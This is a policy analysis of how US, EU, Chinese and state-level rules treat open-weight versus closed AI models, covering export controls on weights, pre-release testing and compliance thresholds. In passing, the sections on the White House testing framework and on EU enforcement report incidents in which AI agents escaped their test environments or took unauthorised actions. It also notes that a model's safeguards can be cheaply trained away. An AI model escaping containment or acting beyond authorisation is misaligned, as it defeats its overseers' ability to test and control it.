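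The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this limit because smaller models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so a lower limit would not have kept them from anyone. Government experts expected the next generation, above the limit, to make threats to national security significantly easier to carry out. The bureau's concerns included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It treated training compute as a reasonable stand-in for capability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

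The control applied only to the model's weights. Customers abroad could still use a controlled model through an app or an API, because the framework put no new restrictions on such access. A Brazilian bank, for example, could have sent questions to the model on an American server, but it would have had great difficulty getting a copy to run in its own data centre.

### Who could receive a copy

The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom tier contained Macau and the listed countries of concern, including China. All other countries, such as Brazil and India, were in the middle.

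A company headquartered in a partner country could receive controlled weights without applying for a licence. Under a standing permission called Licence Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, it could keep the weights anywhere outside the countries of concern if it met certain security conditions. The bureau would presume that it should refuse a licence to a company from any other country. A French company could therefore have kept a controlled American model in a data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company could have expected to be refused a licence even if it planned to keep the model in France.

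Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. The framework waived this rule for permanent staff of companies from the United States and partner countries, so an American developer would not have needed a separate licence for each foreign engineer who worked with the weights.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the security conditions. An outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met a demanding federal standard for cloud security. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet its staff and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern. It also had to keep the weights on devices that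 held no other organisation's data.

A further condition addressed slow theft over a network. The operator had to determine the data rate each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate purpose and cap the connection at that rate. If the capped rate was still high enough to send the whole weight file within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API secured against attempts to extract the weights. A one-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K2 at one byte per parameter, would take six months to send at 63 kilobytes a second. That is roughly ten thousand words of English text every second, so a popular service could well exceed it.

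### Models trained abroad

American export law can also cover foreign products made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this power to control closed models trained outside the United States on advanced chips covered by that law. If a Japanese company had trained a closed model in Osaka on such chips, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in India. Further training on other chips would not have exempted the model.

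On paper, the same applied to a Chinese company that used American chips, although the bureau would have had much less power to enforce this there. The bureau also warned American cloud providers about foreign customers. For example, if an Indian company's American subsidiary rented computers to train a model above the limit, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

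None of these companies would have needed a licence to publish the weights for everyone.

### The exemption for published weights

Under export law, technology counts as published when its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the framework, notes that models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen meet this definition automatically. Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model or where its developer was based.

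The exemption also covered versions that users had trained further, as long as the added training used no more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The reference amount was the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If that was 2 × 10^26 FLOP, users could add 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A company could export such a version without a licence even if it did not publish the weights.

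The exemption would have made it easier for a closed developer to publish its model than to share it with a single foreign customer. To give a copy to a hospital group in India, for example, which would run the model on its own computers, the developer would have needed a licence, and the bureau would probably have refused it. But the developer could have posted the same file on the internet without a licence, and anyone, including the Indian hospitals and the Chinese army, could have downloaded it. Few companies would give away a model that they could sell, so this route would probably have tempted only developers that were already considering publication.

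### The exemption for weaker closed models

The second exemption covered closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal the weights of a model when a better one is free to download. It also wanted to reduce the control's burden on closed developers.

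The legal test used the same reference amount. Let *N* be the compute needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Then the control covered a closed model only if

training compute > 10^26 FLOP and training compute ≥ *N*

In January 2025 the limit was 10^26 because no known open-weight model had used that much training compute. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 2.6 times the compute it used to reach that limit. But a strong enough open release could raise *N* above 10^26 and exempt some closed models from the control.

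Suppose *N* starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer then publishes a much stronger model, and the government finds that matching it takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Closed model | Training compute (FLOP) | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 | No control | No control |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | Licence needed | No control |
| C | 5 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

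B has not changed, but its weights can now go to customers in Brazil or India without a licence under this entry and without any action by its developer, because those customers can already download a better model. C remains controlled until a still stronger open-weight model appears. The published model never needs a licence.

The example assumes that the government can settle on a value for *N*, but the compute needed to reach a given level of capability depends on who trains the model. An unusually efficient developer might publish a model slightly better than B after using only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If *N* is the compute this developer used, B stays under control even though anyone can download a better model. If *N* is the compute that B's developer would have needed to match that model with its own methods, B is exempt. This choice would have mattered by 2026, when the leading Chinese open-weight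 models had been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimates. If *N* were the compute their developers used, those models would never have exempted a closed model from the control.

The framework made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy responsible for comparing models. An exporter could ask for an official classification or classify its own model using published guidance. The choice of benchmarks would have mattered. GLM-5.2, for example, matches GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index but not on Epoch AI's, and an exporter would prefer an index on which open-weight models do well. Most widely used benchmarks are public, and open-weight models score better on those than on private ones, so the test would also have tended to release closed models from control too early.

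If the government had compared the models by capability, the control on each closed model would have lasted about as long as open models took to catch up with it. If that took six months, a developer that could not send its weights to India in January could have sent them in July.

### Why the bureau exempted open weights

The bureau exempted published weights from licensing for several reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also considered the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better, secret training methods. The exemption also fit its general practice.

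The bureau then weighed benefits against risks and concluded that the benefits were greater "for now". Small research groups could use open-weight models to study safety and develop defences, for instance against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that need expertise the leading AI developers lack; the bureau's example was translation services. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models' risks for themselves. Only the developer, its business partners and anyone who has stolen the weights can make full use of a closed model.

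The risk judgement assumed that open-weight models would stay behind, but the framework had no provision to end the exemption if they caught up. The bureau promised only to keep monitoring the risks, as the NTIA had recommended in July 2024. A developer could have published a model trained with 10^27 FLOP without asking permission. The assumption was also at its weakest in January 2025, when the framework came out, because DeepSeek released R1 that month and the gap was at its smallest.

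The bureau's argument for strict licensing also applies to publication. It wanted to refuse licenses by default because a single stolen copy could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. A published copy would give the group the same access with less effort. The exemption therefore made sense only while no open-weight model was dangerous enough to need the control.

### What the framework could have done to the gap

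The control on weights could not have lengthened the lag between closed and open models, because a developer could still publish its weights immediately, whatever the framework required of closed developers. The framework's separate limits on chips might have slowed some developers' progress towards the frontier.

At most, the control could have kept theft from shortening the lag. The security conditions would have made it harder to steal a closed model from a data centre abroad and post it online. But they covered only weights that left the United States, so a thief could still have targeted copies kept there.

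The Bureau of Industry and Security also hoped that slower diffusion would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world. However, open developers largely determine how much time people get. If they match a new closed model after six months, society has six months to prepare, even if the closed developer guards its weights perfectly.

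*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the framework "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. That is a fair description of its likely effect on uncontrolled users, but less so of the framework as a whole, because a closed developer that wanted to keep its weights in data centres around the world would have faced real costs and restrictions.

### How the framework ended

Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the bureau, by then part of the Trump administration, announced it would rescind the framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the framework, said it would publish a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), and promised a replacement.

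The bureau argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation and imposed new requirements on companies. It also said the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Neither objection concerned open weights, so an administration that shared both could still have wanted a narrower control on closed weights, or a control on open ones.

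The bureau seems never to have published the formal repeal. In July 2026, the Federal Register's online record of the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) still linked to an item on the government's agenda called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" and gave no sign that the notice itself had appeared. AGORA lists the framework as defunct, which is accurate in practice. But if no repeal exists, the text remains in the regulations and the bureau could in principle decide to enforce it.

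The bureau dropped the control before anyone had to comply, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked. No exporter had to test whether its closed model was weaker than the best open one, and the government never had to calculate *N*.

### Limits on access in June 2026

The Trump administration later imposed a much stricter control on two closed models. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that in June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's most powerful models. Anthropic would have had to screen all its users to comply, and it took both models offline for everyone instead. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6, then its newest model, only to customers the government had approved.

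These measures restricted API access, which the 2025 framework had deliberately left free. Under the framework, a company in Brazil could not easily have obtained the weights of a controlled model but could have used it through an API. Under the June 2026 order, it could not use the model at all, but it could download GLM-5.2, which came out around the same time, and run it without anyone's approval.

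Limits on customers do not change the lag, but they reduce the lead of lawful users over uncontrolled ones. Fable 5 scores about 162 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the end of May, scores 151.6. A company that used Fable 5 was about 10 points ahead of an attacker who used Kimi K2.6. If the company had to use GPT-5.5 Pro instead, which scores 159.4, its lead shrank to about 8 points. The loss of 2 to 3 points corresponds to roughly two months of frontier progress, although errors in the scores could account for much of the difference.

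The loss becomes more serious when a new open-weight model appears. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, scores 157.3. A company limited to GPT-5.5 Pro would then have been only 2 points ahead of an attacker using Kimi K3, compared with about 5 points if it had Fable 5.

The order did keep foreign attackers from using Anthropic's two models through ordinary accounts. That could be valuable if those models enabled attacks that no other model did. But the order did not affect users outside its controls.

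### Whether the restrictions drove users to open models

Dawn presents the June measures as a boost for open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Its main figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many different models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the platform fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, and DeepSeek now leads by a clear margin.

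The article also quotes customers. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, had come to depend on Fable 5 and says its withdrawal made him see open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, says a product built on a single frontier model is unreliable if the model can suddenly disappear, and that large companies no longer buy from only one AI supplier.

These accounts show that the restrictions gave some customers a reason to look elsewhere, but the OpenRouter figures are poor evidence that the restrictions caused the change. The order came in June, at the end of the period, and two figures five months apart cannot show whether the share fell steadily or suddenly. If it fell steadily, it dropped by more than 4 points a month and lost most of the 22 points before Anthropic withdrew anything.

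Other explanations are at least as plausible. Dawn also reports that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. GLM-5.2 was free to download and came close to the leading closed models on several benchmarks, so some customers would have tried it without any government order. The three companies' combined share also includes Google's, and neither June measure concerned Google.

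The figures have other limits. The remaining 67% includes other companies' closed models as well as open-weight ones. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than a large company with a long contract and software written for one supplier. The three companies' share could also have fallen while use of their models grew, if use of the whole platform grew faster.

Weekly figures from before and after the order would be a better test. If the order was the cause, Anthropic should have lost more than Google, and customers outside the United States should have started leaving sooner after its announcement than after earlier price rises. Without such figures, one can reasonably conclude only that the restrictions may have added to a change already under way.

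Even if many customers switched to open-weight models, the lag would not immediately shorten, because the switch would not make those models more capable. It could shorten later, because open developers also sell access to their own models, and more customers would give them more money to train the next one.

### The testing framework of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 the White House showed the leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. It does not plan to publish the document, so the public knows only what people familiar with it have told reporters. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, summarizes American media coverage of the framework. Developers are to voluntarily submit closed American models that show state-of-the-art cybersecurity and cyberattack abilities on benchmarks. The framework carries out a June executive order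 that gave the government access to certain models within the 30 days before their release.

American open-weight models are outside the framework, although people familiar with it told reporters that the government might review them later if their capabilities improved sharply. According to Xinhua, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will very probably have to go through the tests. But developers and the White House may disagree about what counts as state of the art. Some people in the industry think skipping the supposedly voluntary review would be risky for a company.

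The exclusion seems to cover Chinese open-weight models too. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to this because American startups and larger companies use these models widely. He argues that the government should review them, along with American open-weight models from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may have exempted open-weight models because it wants more American ones after the recent dispute over Chinese ones.

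The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption. It argues that a closed developer controls the model, its safeguards and the servers it runs on, so the government can examine a definite product before customers get access, whereas what becomes of a published model depends on its users. The piece adds that closed models were behind the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests or took unauthorised actions, and that their developers should be responsible for containing them.

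The point about incidents is reasonable, but the argument about control can support the opposite conclusion. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, testing before release matters more for an open model. The published file is also fixed, whereas a closed developer may update its service at any time. Users can alter the file, but testers can try altering it themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

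The exemption may make little difference at first. The framework covers only state-of-the-art cyber capability, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind in that area, so the framework would not cover a typical open release even without the exemption. The exemption matters if an American company publishes the weights of a frontier model, which is when a test before release would be most useful.

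The standard leaves a gap because it moves with the frontier. Suppose the government tests a closed model in January and finds that it can carry out a new kind of attack. By August an open-weight model can do the same, but closed models have advanced and the ability is no longer state of the art. The standard then doesn't call for testing the open-weight model, even though its release is what gives uncontrolled users the ability. The government would at least have learned from the January test what was coming, which would help if it told the people who run vulnerable systems.

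Some observers doubt that governments will keep exempting open-weight models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as strong as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either.

### State laws

California and New York have passed laws that apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law.

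California's law does not exempt open-weight models or forbid their release. It requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, a requirement that no longer applies once the weights are public. The law adds some work before a release but sets no waiting period. It also does not cover most of the models that currently determine the lag, because their developers used far less than 10^26 FLOP of compute.

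## The European Union's duties for systemic-risk models

Like California, the European Union regulates powerful models whether or not their developers publish the weights. Its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and its duties go further. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not forbid publishing a model, however capable, but it requires the developer of any model above the threshold to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

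The duties fall on the *provider* of a *general-purpose AI model*. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and offers it in Europe under its own name, for money or free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, applies the rules. It normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission's AI Office follows them when it enforces the law.

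### Which models carry systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the articles and their explanatory recitals, the Commission should consider the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use. Designation is important for open-weight models because Epoch AI estimates that several of the best were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

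The Commission is supposed to adjust the threshold as technology changes, but it had not done so by July 2026, when the EU amended other parts of the Act. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended text, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

A developer has to count the compute it used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data it threw away. If it started from someone else's weights, it also has to count the compute that went into those. But it can leave out the compute used to train a larger model from which it distilled the new one. A company could therefore train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it private, distil it into a smaller model with another 4 × 10^24, and publish the smaller one without systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated it. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer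 could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. The Commission may therefore learn of a planned open release months before the model is ready to publish. According to the recitals, this early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because it may be harder to make a developer comply once the model is out.

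When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if the Commission accepts the argument. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as a reason to lift them.

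This rebuttal could be particularly useful to open-weight developers. The Commission sets no fixed capability level for "most advanced" because it expects the level to rise with the frontier. An open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but released six months behind the best closed model might therefore lose its systemic-risk status, even if it gave uncontrolled users a dangerous ability for the first time. The White House's testing framework of August 2026 has the same weakness. The Commission could avoid this result, since it considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and can still designate the model later. But the guidelines don't specify how many months or benchmark points behind is far enough.

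### What open-source developers can skip

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties, but only if their model does not carry systemic risk.

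| Duty | Open source, no systemic risk | Not open source, no systemic risk | Any systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

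A model counts as open source under the Act only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence lets anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one that required companies to buy a separate licence once they had a certain number of users. The licence may forbid dangerous uses if those terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

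The developer must not charge for the model either, directly or indirectly. It may sell optional support or a premium version alongside a free model, but it loses the exemption if it requires users to buy maintenance or collects their personal data for commercial gain. A company that publishes its weights can therefore still have the same documentation duties as a closed developer.

### The duties above the threshold

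Article 55 adds four duties for the provider of a systemic-risk model. The provider must evaluate the model, including by *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it do harm. It must also assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure both the model and the computers that hold it.

For closed models, the security duty helps prevent theft from shortening the lag. According to the recitals, security should take account of leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. The AI Office counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident.

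### People who modify a published model

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so the Commission had to decide when doing so makes someone a provider. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so someone modifying it would become a provider above about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

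Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than the limit. By the usual formula, training Llama 3.1 405B on another 100 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 50,000 times below the limit. Yet a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may pose a much greater risk than the original. The change could therefore meet the Commission's principle but use far too little compute to meet its measure. The guidelines leave room for case-by-case judgement, but most people who remove a model's safeguards would not become its provider, and the AI Office would struggle to find them if they did.

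The one-third measure also seems to leave a small gap around the threshold. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. Training the resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the first developer stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third. Neither would have systemic-risk duties unless the Commission stepped in.

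### One open release under the Code of Practice

Article 55 states the duties in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts, turns them into specific steps in its chapter on safety and security for systemic-risk models. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

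Suppose a company in Singapore signs the code and plans an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It settles its computing budget on 1 March 2027 and wants to publish the weights on 1 September. It has to notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it has until 12 April to adopt a safety and security framework, and must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A company that decided to publish much sooner would still need its framework in place two weeks before release.

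In the framework, the company divides risks into tiers, explains which it considers acceptable and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached. During training, it runs quick tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of compute.

The company has to complete a full risk assessment before 1 September. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, the company tests the model, works out how the harm could occur and estimates its likelihood and severity. It may also study what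 other available models can do to account for marginal risk.

The company must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions, for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and for models shown to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exception could save an open developer work if its model resembles an earlier open-weight model. It should not apply to an open-weight model that merely scores the same as a closed one, because the closed model's safety may depend on filters and monitoring that the open model's users can remove.

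### Whether an unacceptable risk would stop the release

Suppose the tests show that a skilled attacker could use the Singapore model to break into hospital networks, and the company's framework rates that risk as unacceptable. Under its commitments as a signatory, the company would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could publish the weights on 1 September only if the new safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

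The same finding would hold back an open release more than a closed one. If the company offered the model through an API, it could restrict hacking tasks to verified security teams. Before publishing the weights, it would have to remove the ability, for example by training a new version on different data, or wait until hospitals had better defences. It might reasonably launch the API in September and withhold the weights for a year. A duty that is formally the same for both kinds of model can therefore act as a release threshold for open ones.

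But each company decides for itself what risk is acceptable. The code requires companies to justify their criteria but sets no common limit, so a company with more lenient criteria could publish a model that another would withhold. The Act also does not require developers to get permission before publishing. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. The Commission can also demand changes, but for an open-weight model it would need to act before the files went online.

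### Which duties survive publication

Testing remains useful after publication. As new methods of altering a model appear, the developer can try them on its own copy. If they produce something dangerous, it can warn people and hold back the next version. The code requires continued monitoring and a review of the framework at least once a year.

Reducing the risk becomes much harder, since users can keep the flawed version. But the developer can still help potential victims, for example by telling software companies which vulnerabilities the model is good at finding.

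The duty to report incidents also continues, but the developer has no records of what users outside its control do, so it would have to learn of most incidents from hosting companies, researchers, victims or the news. An attacker who uses several models may leave no sign of which one helped.

The duty to protect the weights from theft in practice ends when the developer publishes them, as it does in California. Until then, the duty matters as much as it does for a closed model, because a thief who takes the weights in June has them three months before a September release. After publication, the developer still has to protect unpublished versions and the servers it uses to offer the model.

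### Developers outside Europe

The Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the European market (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, one way to do this is to upload the model for the first time to a public site from which people in the EU can download it. The company that uploads the model is the provider, not the site that hosts it. A Chinese developer that posts weights on Hugging Face as part of its business therefore comes under the Act even if it has no office and sells nothing in Europe.

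A developer based outside the EU whose model carries systemic risk must have a European representative, who keeps the documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office. The representative must resign and inform the office if the developer appears to be breaking the rules. The Commission can contact the representative, but this does not give it control over a company whose staff and money are elsewhere.

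A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If a European company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission will treat that company as the model's provider. Such an exclusion would mostly affect people who respect licences, such as a hospital in Lyon that would lose lawful use of the model. It would not prevent an attacker there from downloading the model from any site that had a copy.

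When a developer has to comply depends on when it released the model. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released after that date, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models, such as Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as a single model, so an update released in 2026 could keep the 2027 deadline if it was built from the same run as an older model.

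Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the companies that have signed the code. All except Anthropic have published the weights of some models. The article names no Chinese signatory, but its list is not complete. A Chinese developer that did not sign would have the same legal duties but would not have made the code's specific promise about unacceptable risks.

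### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a startup with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine would be three quarters of its annual turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

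The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler is probably closer to the events, because his firm represents model providers before the office. He adds that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

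Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says the replies concern safety and security, but the number matches Mondaq's group of companies with missing training summaries, so it is unclear whether the Chinese developers had to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities or only what data they used. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

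Several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments then led the Commission to mention its strongest power. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall of a closed model can be complete because the developer can switch off access. A recall of an open-weight model could make the developer delete its download page and European companies stop offering the model. Lawful users would then lose the model, but uncontrolled users would still have it.

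Published weights do make the testing part of enforcement easier. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, and that it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission needs those companies' cooperation to test a closed model thoroughly, but it can download an open one and try to alter it as an attacker would.

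### The burden on open developers

A developer that gives its model away usually earns less from it than one that charges for every request, but above the threshold it has to pay for the same tests and paperwork. It also remains responsible for a model it can no longer control. Such a developer might keep the weights private or exclude Europe from the release. The law would then make the most capable open-weight models scarcer without prohibiting them, and European researchers and small companies would lose the most.

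Defenders of the rules can reply that the duties grow with the risk. Samwald and colleagues make proportionality one of the code's principles, so a model with little dangerous capability needs less testing and documentation. They also allow simpler procedures for small companies. The recitals exclude people who develop models for scientific research or as a hobby. A company that can pay for 10^25 FLOP of training can normally also pay for a risk assessment.

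This addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about openness. The recitals list how a model is released and whether its safeguards can be removed among the factors that affect systemic risk. If the duties grow with the risk, a developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model should have to do more than one that keeps the same model behind an API. People who think such a model should stay closed for a while will see this as the purpose of the rules. But a heavy burden would be hard to justify for a model with little marginal risk, so it matters a great deal whether the AI Office accepts a simple assessment for such models.

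The duties need not delay a release by much. A developer can write its framework and run many of the tests while it trains the model, so a well-prepared company might lose only a few weeks at the end. A company that discovers an unacceptable risk could lose months. It is unclear whether the duties have delayed any open-weight release, because companies rarely explain why they postpone a model, and a delay could equally come from a shortage of chips or a disappointing test result. The duties are unlikely to have delayed the leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026, since their developers would probably have had Article 55 duties only if the Commission had designated the models.

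## China's draft controls on exporting model weights

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. American and European rules have limited force over these companies, but the Chinese government can regulate them directly. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on the most capable Chinese models. The proposal treats publishing a model's weights for the first time as a kind of export.

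Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, estimated in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (July 2026) that Chinese developers supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open-weight language models. A rule that binds all of them could change open models' lag behind the frontier far more than a measure against one company. Suppose three Chinese developers publish 6, 7 and 8 months after the frontier, and the fastest developer elsewhere publishes after 12. The lag grows by one month if only the fastest Chinese developer stops publishing, but by six months if Beijing stops all three.

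### The meetings of July 2026

Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that China's Commerce Ministry had led meetings about limiting foreign access to advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai reportedly took part. Two of the sources said the talks covered closed models as well as more open ones, and that limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear when or whether the limits would take effect. Transpacifica adds that the government already had the power to block open releases. Webster, commenting on the Reuters report, inferred from the government's restraint that officials did not yet think open weights were dangerous enough to justify using that power.

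That same month, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech calling for open source and sharing, but the ministries were already working on new controls. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a Taiwanese summary of Chinese state media, the ministries began this work in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies, so the July meetings were probably part of it. Two Beijing lawyers quoted in the article say the ministries kept adjusting the technical criteria as the industry advanced and adopted several of the companies' suggestions.

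### The draft and the registration duty

The result was Announcement No. 48, which the Commerce Ministry issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Only one of its two parts is in force.

Part of China's controls is still a draft, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six AI technologies that the draft would prohibit from export and 17 that it would restrict by requiring a licence. The ministries took public comments until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by the middle of that month. Ding and Anderson, in the Bloomberg report *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* of 17 November, still describe the controls as a proposal.

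The other part took effect on 16 October. Until the new catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies. This applies if the company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also applies to exports that were already under way on 16 October. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

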